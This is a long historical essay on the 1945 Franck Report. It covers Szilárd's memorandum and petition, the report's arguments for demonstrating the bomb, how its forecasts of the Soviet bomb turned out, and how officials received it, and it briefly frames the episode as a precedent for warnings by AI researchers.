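# The 1945 Franck Report as a precedent for warnings by AI researchers

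## The Chicago laboratory and how the report came to be written

The Franck Report is a secret memorandum that seven scientists of the American atomic bomb project finished in Chicago on 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. They wrote it for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and advised him against dropping the new weapon on Japan without warning. It is named after the physicist James Franck, who chaired their committee. The government went ahead as planned. In the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI), some people treat the episode as a precedent for warnings about a technology from the people who build it. Whether the precedent fits depends partly on how much the seven knew when they wrote and whether anyone had asked them to write, details that short retellings leave out.

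### A laboratory inside a secret

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, at several sites. Scientists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs, while large plants in Tennessee and Washington State produced the explosive material. The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago, whose name was a cover, worked on reactors and on plutonium, the artificial element that fuelled one of the two bomb types. Its physicists started the world's first reactor in December 1942, in squash courts under the university's stadium, as Vaynman (2005) recounts in *Nuclear Time Capsule*. The physicist Arthur Compton led the laboratory, which a civilian research office oversaw until the Army took over in April 1943.

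Groves ran the project on the rule that each worker should know only what the job required, which was called compartmentalization. Many people on the project did not know that they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The senior scientists in Chicago knew, but had difficulty talking about it. The physicist Nina Byers writes, in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002), that the Army ordered Met Lab staff to meet only in twos and threes, and that the younger scientists organised seminars anyway. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he had no idea his seniors were already discussing the same questions.

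Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, was one of those seniors. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade the US government to pursue the bomb in 1939. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), which he recorded on tape around 1960, he complains repeatedly about secrecy. Robert Hutchins, the president of the university, learned how close the bomb was only in the spring of 1945, from Szilárd, although the laboratory had been on his campus for three years. Shortly before the first test, in July, the Army stopped telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, and Szilárd inferred that the test was near.

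Secrecy also limited whom the scientists could approach in government. Szilárd saw no point in raising the future of the bomb with Groves or with the two science administrators in Washington, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. He could not go to mid-level officials, because they did not know the project existed. The President was the only person he felt sure the scientists had a right to address.

### Why the dissent arose in Chicago

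By early 1945 the Met Lab had solved its main technical problems. The plutonium plants were running, and people in Chicago had spare time. Scientists at Los Alamos were racing to finish the bomb, and few stopped to ask whether they should. Byers names Joseph Rotblat as a notable exception, and cites an interview in which Richard Feynman admitted, with some regret, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

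Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. With Germany beaten, Szilárd recalled, "it was not clear what we were working for." In *Case study* (1976), her account of the laboratory, the historian Alice Kimball Smith writes that the researchers' attention moved at the same point from military necessity to the ethics of using the bomb and its control after the war.

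The project's leaders still saw a purpose for the bomb, and they had been considering Japan as a target since at least May 1943. Byers quotes minutes from that month in which a military policy committee favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. She also quotes Groves's note of a March 1945 conversation with the Under Secretary of War, in which the two agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. The scientists who felt in 1945 that the aim had changed were therefore right about their own aim, but they were probably wrong if they supposed that the government had ever meant the bomb only for Germany.

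Franck had served in the German army's chemical warfare programme in the First World War, at first at the front and later in Berlin, where he tested gas masks and was one of the test subjects. He later won a Nobel Prize in physics, resigned his chair in Göttingen in 1933 in public protest against the Nazi race laws, and moved to the United States in 1935. When Compton asked him to head the Met Lab's chemistry division, he accepted on condition that, if the United States was first to have a bomb ready, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. This account appears in *James Franck* (2010), a biographical article by his grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel, who takes it from Smith's history of the scientists' movement. At least one member of the later committee had therefore asked for a say on the bomb's use before he started work, and had not simply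 changed his mind when Germany lost.

### Earlier attempts to be heard

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had appealed directly to President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to open talks on international control before an arms race with the Soviet Union could start. Under international control, an international body would supervise nuclear materials and plants. Roosevelt listened politely, but Churchill was angry, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea.

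The first collective effort in Chicago was the Jeffries report of November 1944. Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, chaired a committee on what should become of nuclear work after the war, and both Franck and the physicist Enrico Fermi sat on it. Most of the resulting "Prospectus on Nucleonics" (a new word for nuclear science and engineering) dealt with research and industry, but towards the end it called for an international administration with police powers over nuclear weapons. It dealt with the postwar world and did not address how to use the bomb in the war still being fought. Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), a history of the scientists' movement, returns throughout to this general programme of approaching Russia and making the bomb serve peace.

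Szilárd made the next attempt, which was less orderly. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in which he warned of an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the use of the bomb, and proposed a system of international controls. He also asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could give the government their views. Albert Einstein wrote a letter of introduction, although Szilárd could not tell him what the memorandum was about. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilárd an appointment for 8 May. He then showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Szilárd learned minutes later that Roosevelt had died.

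Szilárd knew nobody who could reach Harry Truman. He reasoned that a project so large must employ someone from Kansas City, Truman's political base, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read the memorandum and sent him on to James Byrnes, a former senior official living as a private citizen in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilárd went there at the end of May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director. None of them understood why they were seeing Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State and had already named as his personal representative on the group advising on the bomb.

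Szilárd told Byrnes that if the United States used the bomb, or even tested it, Russia might soon become an atomic power too. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, there was no uranium in Russia. Szilárd answered that low-grade ore would be enough, and that nobody could responsibly claim such a large country had none. Byrnes then said that the government had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to see a result before it paid for more research. He also thought a show of American military strength might make Russia more manageable in Eastern Europe, and reminded Szilárd that, as a Hungarian, he could hardly want Russian troops to stay in Hungary. Szilárd shared the worry about Russia but was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that a show of strength would help.

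This account is Szilárd's, from memory, and it is unflattering to Byrnes. Szilárd did concede in hindsight that keeping the bomb secret until the government had a policy would have been useless, because a government makes no policy until it is under pressure. Accounts of how the meeting ended differ slightly. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Byrnes flatly refused to pass the memorandum to Truman, whereas Szilárd remembered an inconclusive argument, followed by complete indifference when the talk turned to the future of the research.

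On the way home Szilárd stopped in Washington to see J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, who was there to advise the same group. Oppenheimer was against surprising the Russians, but thought they would understand if the United States told them before using the bomb on Japan. Szilárd replied that they would "understand it only too well."

### The Interim Committee and Compton's briefing

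That group was the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired. He had set it up in early May to advise on atomic policy, including the use of the bomb. Its other members included Byrnes, Bush, Conant, two officials from the Navy and State departments, and Karl Compton, who was the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur's brother. Four physicists advised them as the Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

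The committee met on 31 May and 1 June. Its members considered giving Japan a warning or demonstration but rejected the idea for practical reasons, which the history *The Manhattan Project* sets out: the bomb might fail to explode, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value. On 1 June, on Byrnes's motion, the committee agreed to advise Stimson that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Byers writes that some historians believe Truman saw Byrnes later that day and made the decision then. Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June.

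Stimson's committee had allowed the four panel members to tell their colleagues that it existed. On 2 June Compton briefed the Met Lab staff, and the burst of activity that followed led to Franck's committee. How much Compton disclosed is uncertain. According to the museum's page on *The Franck Report* (2017), he reported the conclusions of Stimson's committee. Byers thinks he told senior staff about that committee but apparently not that it would advise immediate use of the bomb, and she doubts that he did not know this himself.

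### Seven members and five days

Accounts differ on who created Franck's committee. In the museum's account, a group led by Franck founded it after the briefing, and Vaynman also writes that Franck formed it himself. According to Szilárd, the trip to Spartanburg caused an uproar at the laboratory after Groves summoned Bartky and told him that Szilárd had gravely breached security by handing Byrnes a secret document. Szilárd said that Compton appointed the committee to calm things down and bring the discussion into proper channels. Von Hippel also names Compton but describes different circumstances. In his account, Franck wrote a first draft of his ideas on 5 June, and the next day Compton appointed six panels on the postwar implications of nuclear energy, with Franck in charge of the one on social and political questions.

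The evidence suggests that Compton appointed the committee. Szilárd, who was a member, credited him and had no obvious motive to favour his director. The finished paper was also a numbered secret document in the laboratory's name, one of six copies. But if von Hippel's dates are right, Franck was already writing when the appointment came, which may be why later writers call the committee his. Compton's role matters for the comparison with AI companies. The Franck Report was a dissent, but the committee wrote it with its manager's permission and sent it through official channels rather than leaking it.

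*The Franck Report* (1945) lists seven names on its title page. Franck chaired the committee. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist and practised writer, wrote the text. Szilárd pressed the case against using the bomb on Japan. Glenn Seaborg led the team that had worked out the chemistry of plutonium, and later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. J. C. Stearns, a physicist, was running the laboratory under Compton, and that spring he had surveyed Japanese cities for the committee that chose the bomb's targets. Donald Hughes was a physicist and J. J. Nickson a physician on the health side of the laboratory; their contributions to the text are harder to trace. The editors of Szilárd's *Reminiscences* add an eighth member, the chemist Thorfinn Hogness, but his name is not on the report.

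They finished in five days. Franck found it hard to set out his ideas in English and gave Rabinowitch a page of notes to work from. The early drafts dealt almost entirely with international control, until Szilárd read them and urged Rabinowitch to argue for demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before any use on a city. This became the most famous part of the report, and Franck had been moving the same way. In his draft of 5 June he had written that the bomb would probably not be needed to defeat Japan, and von Hippel treats the demonstration as Franck's idea, one that Compton had already put to the Interim Committee on 31 May. Rabinowitch later credited both Franck and Szilárd with the emphasis on not using the bomb, which seems about right. The report's fallback proposal, to put off even a demonstration if international control looked hopeless, is close to what Szilárd had told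 Byrnes two weeks earlier.

In the preamble, the seven described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They said this knowledge obliged them to offer suggestions, though they claimed no authority on national or international policy. They wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for what others did with their discoveries, but that scientists no longer could because of the scale of nuclear weapons.

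They also wrote that they hoped Stimson's creation of the Interim Committee showed that the government had recognised the problem. Further on, they discussed an attack on Japan without warning as one possible course, which the country's highest political leaders should weigh carefully. They would probably have written differently if they had known that the Interim Committee had already recommended such an attack, so the text gives some support to Byers's view that Compton had kept the recommendation from them. If so, the seven spent those five days arguing about a question they thought was still open, although Stimson's advisers had answered it on 1 June.

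## What the Franck Report argued and how its forecasts turned out

The seven committee members were writing for officials responsible for defending the United States, and they based their argument mainly on American security. They thought that only an international agreement could protect the country from nuclear weapons, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. The public first read this argument in a version published in 1946, which differs from the original typescript in several places, including some that affect the numbers and the logic.

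### Why the country could not protect itself alone

Franck and colleagues first considered keeping the discoveries secret. They expected this to work for a few years at most, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science. The British knew nearly everything except some engineering processes, and the French could catch up quickly. The Russians had understood the implications of nuclear power by 1940 and had enough research experience to repeat the American work. Secrecy would also become harder in peacetime, when the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue related work.

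The Franck Report also argued that cornering the world's uranium would not guarantee safety. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia, and Russia was already mining radium on its own territory. The chance that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land had no large uranium reserves was too small to rely on, as Szilárd had told Byrnes.

The Franck Report also argued that building more bombs than any other country would not make the United States safe, even though American industry could do it. A rival that feared being outnumbered might be even more tempted to strike first. It could hide bombs in every major American city and explode them all at once, while the United States would have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were widely dispersed.

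The Franck Report supported this with rough estimates. In ten years, a bomb with perhaps 20 kg of active material might explode at 6% efficiency, so that 1.2 kg would undergo fission. The report equated this to 20,000 tons of TNT, which roughly matches the known yield of about 17,000 tons per kilogram fissioned. Such a bomb would destroy about 3 square miles of a city, and larger ones, still weighing under a ton, more than 10. A country that used ten tons of atomic explosive in a surprise attack could destroy 500 square miles or more. The report did not show how it reached that last figure, but it looks cautious, since ten tons would fill about 500 of the 20 kg bombs, enough to destroy some 1,500 square miles. The report added that an attacker could easily pick a hundred American targets of five square miles each whose combined loss would cripple the country.

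Without an agreement, the Franck Report found no protection except dispersing the major cities and essential industries until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. It gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the true figure, an error corrected in the published version. The report admitted that the difficulties were "staggering", and said it raised dispersal to show what the country would face if diplomacy failed.

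### Demonstrate the bomb, or delay even that

The committee believed that every major power had reason to want an agreement. Even Russia, which had plenty of space and the power to move its people, would "shudder" at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad. If mistrust was the only obstacle, how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. Other countries would find it hard to believe that a nation sincerely wanted to abolish such an indiscriminate weapon after building it in secret and suddenly using it. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, since ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its major cities.

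The Franck Report therefore proposed that, if international agreement was possible, the United States should demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It could then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries joined in supervising it. Under this proposal, the United States could still bomb Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular area.

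The Franck Report's advice in case effective control seemed unlikely is less well known. In that case, it described an early attack on Japan as even less advisable, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations." An arms race would begin as soon as the world knew the bomb worked, and the United States had reason to delay it. The country had needed three years and enormous plants to make explosive from the rare isotope uranium-235, or to use that isotope to make plutonium. According to the report, it was close to a second stage, in which it would convert the much more common isotopes of uranium and thorium. This stage could supply a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the report advised, the United States should hold back even a demonstration, so that its rivals would not know whether the bomb worked.

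The pessimistic case seems the weaker half of the report because it fits poorly with what the committee had said about secrecy, though it does not quite contradict it. A government whose physicists understand fission may still hesitate to pay for huge factories while it doubts that a bomb will work, so hiding the success could delay it even when the science is public. But the plan called for five or six years of silence, and the committee had expected secrecy to work for only "a few years". In their summary they acknowledged part of this problem, conceding that leaks might start the race anyway, that secret development would add to distrust, and that the public might not support further work without a demonstration. The version Franck and colleagues published puts similar doubts in the main argument as well, and leaves out the passage on the second stage.

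In both cases the reasoning is mostly practical rather than moral. The committee did write of "wholesale destruction of civilian life", but in a sentence about whether Americans would support it. Another sentence, which an Army censor blotted out and the historian Alex Wellerstein later deciphered, concerns America's reputation. As Wellerstein (2012) reads it in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, the committee feared that early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

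The Franck Report also answered Byrnes's argument that Congress would want a result for its money. The United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war. The report concluded that Americans would accept keeping a weapon for an extreme emergency.

### How control would work

The committee thought international control was difficult but achievable, and described two forms. The simpler was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines, and each country would get too little ore to separate bomb material on a large scale. This would also rule out nuclear power, but countries could still produce radioactive materials for science and industry.

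The other form required more trust. Countries could produce as much as they liked, while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium mined. The accounts might have to cover thorium too, because a country could use the same pound of fissile material repeatedly to make more from thorium. A country might also build up a large legal stock, leave the agreement and quickly turn the stock into bombs. To prevent this, the Franck Report suggested denaturing the material, which meant diluting it with other isotopes so that it would still fuel a reactor but would not work in a weapon. The original version added that a country could undo this with a purification process that would take two or three years to develop. Denaturing would therefore give other countries a warning period. The published version leaves out the possibility of purification, which makes the method sound safer than the committee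 believed it was.

The Franck Report insisted on inspection whatever form an international agreement took, because signatures alone would not be enough. Any attempt to obstruct the inspectors should count as leaving the agreement. Vaynman credits Franck and his colleagues with recognizing that governments could stop the spread of weapons by controlling nuclear materials. The report also argued that nobody could corner the uranium supply. The two claims are compatible because an international board with access to every country could monitor mines in Russia, which the United States could not do by buying up ore elsewhere.

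### The forecast of the Soviet bomb

The committee wrote that after the first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level with the United States if it kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and about three weeks after Hiroshima.

That is very close, and much closer than most later forecasts, including some by people who knew more secrets. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a historian's study of these predictions, collected the following:

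| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Szilárd | October 1945 | About 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
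| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Szilárd's estimate in October was longer than the one he had signed in June. Groves did not change his mind. According to War on the Rocks, he wrote in a 1948 magazine article that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even with complete American blueprints.

The committee was right about the physics. According to Time, researchers at Rand who studied Russian papers from 1939 and 1940 judged Soviet nuclear physics to be as advanced as any other country's. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that about 10 kg of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. War with Germany stopped the work before they could publish.

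Uranium was a bigger obstacle than the committee supposed. Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, and the shortage badly slowed the Soviet project. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved about a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Franck Report had mentioned in passing that Russia's "sphere of influence" might hold ore, and those territories turned out to matter more than Russia's own land.

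Gordin argues that the physicists came closest partly by luck. Groves correctly identified what would hold the Soviets back (ore, ruined industry and the needs of a hungry population), but he did not foresee how far Stalin would go in overriding these constraints. The Soviets had planned to have a bomb sooner than they did. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, reproduces a June 1946 resolution requiring the designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. If they had met that deadline, the committee's estimate would have been too long.

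The Soviets roughly caught up with the United States in bomb design within the forecast eight to ten years, but not in the number of bombs. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway dates the first American hydrogen device, which yielded ten megatons, to November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and one of the modern two-stage type in November 1955. Their stockpile was still about a tenth of the American one in 1954, and they set out to match it only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

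### What the committee missed

The committee expected other countries to rediscover the bomb's principles and did not mention spying, but the Soviets also stole those principles during the war. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. Goncharov and colleagues confirm that the first Soviet bomb copied the American one as closely as its makers could manage, though they checked the design with their own experiments and calculations. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. The forecast of three or four years was therefore accurate partly because of the spying.

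The committee underestimated the bomb's power. It expected a yield of 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years' time, although the published report says that 20,000 tons may be possible "at present". The bomb dropped on Hiroshima eight weeks after the report yielded about 15,000 tons, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). It burned 4.4 square miles, according to D. F. Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960*, while the committee had estimated 3 square miles for a somewhat stronger bomb.

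Hydrogen bombs upset the Franck Report's calculations. The American device of 1952 was 500 times as powerful as the bomb the report had described for 1955. The Franck committee may have had some inkling of this, because the original text calls the new weapon "a million times more destructive" than the German rocket bomb. A censor changed "million" to "thousand", and Wellerstein thinks this was probably because the larger number hinted at the hydrogen bomb. But the report's argument does not take that possibility into account, and it undermines the plan for dispersing cities. A Russian study described by Holloway concluded that the roughly 1,000 American fission bombs of 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert with thermonuclear weapons, and scattering factories would not have helped much.

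The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would probably lead to war. The committee imagined bombs arriving by aircraft or already hidden in cities, and worried that retaliating would be difficult. Long-range missiles, which the Soviets began developing from captured German designs, removed much of that difficulty, which is partly why the predicted war has not happened. The committee also dismissed the idea that fear of retaliation could keep a country safe, but the leaders of both superpowers came to rely on it. Holloway believes that Kennedy and Khrushchev held back during the Cuban crisis because each knew the other understood what a war would mean. He also thinks they came very close to war, so its absence does not prove that the committee's fear was unreasonable.

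The Franck committee's worst forecast concerned American opinion. Its members doubted that the public would support being the first to use the bomb on civilians, and were certain that people who learned what it could do would back every attempt to make its use impossible. In a Gallup poll taken between 10 and 15 August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings and 10% disapproved (Gallup 2005). Later that month, Gallup found that 69% considered the development of the bomb a good thing. In an October poll, only 2% named controlling the bomb as the country's most important problem for the coming year, far behind jobs and strikes (Jackson 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*).

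Public disapproval of using poison gas against Japan was already falling when the Franck Report compared atomic weapons to gas. It fell from 75% in September 1944 to 65% in March 1945 and 54% by June, according to the National WWII Museum. In the report's defence, it referred to a public "enlightened" about the effects of atomic weapons, and Gallup asked its question in the week that Japan surrendered. Opinion on the bombings did shift over the following decades. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 35% of Americans called them justified, 31% called them unjustified, and a third were unsure.

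### Did Hiroshima cause the arms race?

People who praise the report often suggest that ignoring it had consequences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) says that officials ignored the advice, the bombs fell, and "the race for armaments followed." A summary of Cirincione in *Eighty Year Ago* goes further and says that ignoring the warnings helped produce today's nuclear world.

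The obvious objection is that Stalin already had an atomic project before Hiroshima, so the bombing could hardly have provoked him into starting one. In September 1942, the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Soviet agencies had been collecting intelligence on Western nuclear research since 1941, and the Wilson Center argues that Hiroshima therefore shocked Stalin less than one might expect.

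But the Soviet project was small until August 1945. Holloway estimates in his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that it had about 1,000 people or fewer early that year, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a State Defense Committee (1945) decree that put the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge of a special committee to build the bomb, find uranium at home and abroad, and increase spying. The following January, Stalin told the project's scientific director to spare no expense. Russia's nuclear industry still dates its founding to 20 August 1945 (TASS, 2025). The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb, also places the start of the full-scale programme after the bombings.

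Hiroshima clearly sped up the Soviet project, but a demonstration might well have had the same effect. The Franck Report had predicted that, without an agreement, the race would be on in earnest by the morning after the first "demonstration of the existence of nuclear weapons", and a desert test in front of foreign observers would have been such a demonstration. According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin was already talking about speeding up the work at the Potsdam conference in July, after Truman hinted at a new weapon, although Holloway found no sign that Stalin acted on this before Hiroshima.

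Stalin's earlier behaviour somewhat supports the committee's advice to delay. He had years of intelligence that a bomb was feasible but committed few resources until the Americans proved it. However, for most of that time he was fighting for survival against Germany, so he might not have waited once the war was over.

Using the bomb on a city may have mattered more for trust. Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin saw the attack as directed against the Soviet Union and became harder to deal with to avoid looking intimidated. The committee had predicted distrust, but expected it to come from horror at an indiscriminate weapon. Their larger assumption, that Russia wanted an agreement and only lacked trust, looks doubtful. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's hope that openness could lead to cooperation, but gave up that view while writing.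 He now thinks that telling Stalin about the bomb beforehand might have eased relations somewhat, but that Stalin would have wanted his own anyway.

The bombing therefore probably brought the arms race forward and made it more hostile, but the evidence does not show that following the committee's advice would have prevented the race. Some of the disagreement is about when a race begins. The Carnegie Council (2010) says this one began "in earnest" with the Soviet test of 1949, when there were two nuclear powers. Later escalations also had their own causes. Beria had shelved his scientists' 1949 recommendation to go ahead with a hydrogen bomb, and took it up only when Truman announced the American programme early in 1950. Stalin signed the orders within a month.

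## How the report and the petition were received, and what the scientists achieved after the war

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left it with one of Stimson's assistants. According to the museum's page on the Franck Report, Stimson was in town. It is uncertain whether he ever read the report. He probably knew its main arguments, because on 26 June George Harrison, who chaired the Interim Committee in Stimson's absence, sent him a summary, which Burr includes in his collection of documents. By then the committee had rejected the report's advice.

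### The Scientific Panel's answer

In a covering note, Arthur Compton asked Stimson to study the report, but he thought Franck's committee had overlooked two things: using the bomb would probably save many lives overall, and if nobody used it in this war, the world "would have no adequate warning" of what the next one would be like. The first complaint was a little unfair, since the committee had written that the loss of trust abroad might outweigh the American lives saved. The second was a real disagreement, because Compton thought that without a "military demonstration", by which he meant an attack, the world might not make the sacrifices that lasting security required.

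The Scientific Panel, which included Compton, gave its view on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). The four physicists reported that their colleagues disagreed about the first use of the bomb, and said that they themselves leaned towards using it at once to save American lives. They could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation.

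In its two pages, the panel gave no reasons for its judgement about Japan. It didn't mention the technical worries that people often use to explain this finding, that the bomb might be a dud and that the United States had too few to waste. The fear of a dud came up at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May, and Stimson wrote about the shortage of bombs in a magazine article in 1947. The panel ended by disclaiming any "special competence" in political and military problems, although whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was such a problem.

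The four panel members may not have agreed among themselves. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow wrote that his friend Lawrence had favoured a demonstration, and that the panel had debated it for about an hour. Lawrence wrote back after the surrender that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes, and that Oppenheimer had argued hardest that only destroying a city would be convincing. By then Lawrence had some reason to play down his doubts, since the bomb appeared to have ended the war.

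*The Franck Report and Its Critics* recounts that on 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel and repeated its own advice of 1 June. But the committee also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb when they met in July, an idea that many of the project's scientists shared, whether or not they supported Franck. At the meeting, Truman only hinted at the bomb.

### Would a demonstration have worked?

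Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) point out in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* that the panel had answered a different question from the one Franck's committee raised. The committee wanted to show the bomb to the United Nations to make an agreement easier after the war. The panel asked whether showing it to Japan would end the war. The panel's finding could therefore be correct without refuting the report.

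The practical objections to a demonstration had partial answers. The test in New Mexico on 16 July showed that the plutonium design worked, and the weapon's designers trusted the simpler uranium design enough to use it untested. A third bomb would have been ready around 17 August, and the invasion of Japan was not due until November, so using one bomb for a demonstration would have meant a delay of a week or two. That delay would still have mattered, because people were dying across Asia while the war went on.

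It is harder to say how Japan's leaders would have reacted. Yoshida and von Hippel consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across. The fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence. They think a forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been a better site, because the explosion would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres wide. They say this could "possibly" have impressed the government as much as the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were 700 and 950 kilometres from Tokyo.

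Wellerstein is more doubtful. In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, he asks what good a harmless explosion would have done if an atomic bomb on a real city was not enough by itself. Japan's Supreme Council met to discuss surrender within six hours of the Soviet declaration of war, a much faster response than to Hiroshima. However, the Emperor's surrender broadcast mentioned the new bomb but not the Soviet attack.

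The panel was probably right that a demonstration was unlikely to end the war, though it seems to have been guessing. Franck's committee cared more about holding off an arms race, and Yoshida and von Hippel doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have done so, given Stalin's paranoia. They also doubt that the taboo against using nuclear weapons would have become as strong without the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

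### Szilárd's petition

By early July Szilárd no longer expected to change the government's mind, but he wanted the scientists to go on record. He drafted a petition to Truman and sent copies to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In his cover letter of 4 July 1945, he wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", and that a short petition was no place for arguments about expediency. He added that many Americans blamed individual Germans for failing to protest when protest could have cost them their lives or liberty, while the project's scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

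The first version, dated 3 July and published as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". It compared the American bombing of Japanese cities with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. It asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Szilárd rewrote the petition after colleagues objected to the wording.

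The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July. Szilárd removed both of those passages and asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, the petition asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The change was smaller than it looks, because the body of the first version had already allowed for reconsideration if Japan rejected public terms. Szilárd also added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers had uncontrolled atomic weapons, which brought the petition closer to the Franck Report's national security argument. Neither version asked for a demonstration.

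Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, tried to establish how many people signed. He was a microbiologist who had worked at Oak Ridge during the war and signed there, and decades later he went through the file in the National Archives. Accounts of "the petition" mix up several documents:

| Document | Signatures | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | 59 (never submitted) | No use in the present phase of the war |
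| Another version, 13 July | 18 | Essentially the same message, according to Gest |
| Chicago, 17 July | 70, including Szilárd | No use unless Japan has refused published terms |
| Oak Ridge, July | At least 67 | Describe and demonstrate the bomb before unrestricted use |

Compton recalled Szilárd giving him a figure of 67 for the final Chicago version. Gest also counts 67, and the editors of Szilárd's *Reminiscences* found 68 names on the copy that came back to him. The full list has 70. The phrase "seventy other scientists" on the museum's *Szilard Petition* page is off by one, because Szilárd is among the 70. People had signed several typed copies and loose sheets, which probably explains the small differences. Some writers give a total of about 150, which comes from adding the last three rows. That is a fair estimate of how many scientists signed some protest, but it overstates the support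 for Szilárd's own text, because the Oak Ridge signers had asked for something else.

Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilárd and Nickson, are on the Chicago list, which does not include Franck himself. Bartky signed, as did Eugene Wigner, who had led the design of the reactors that made the plutonium. Wigner also carried the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the Army stopped it, objecting that it implied a usable bomb existed.

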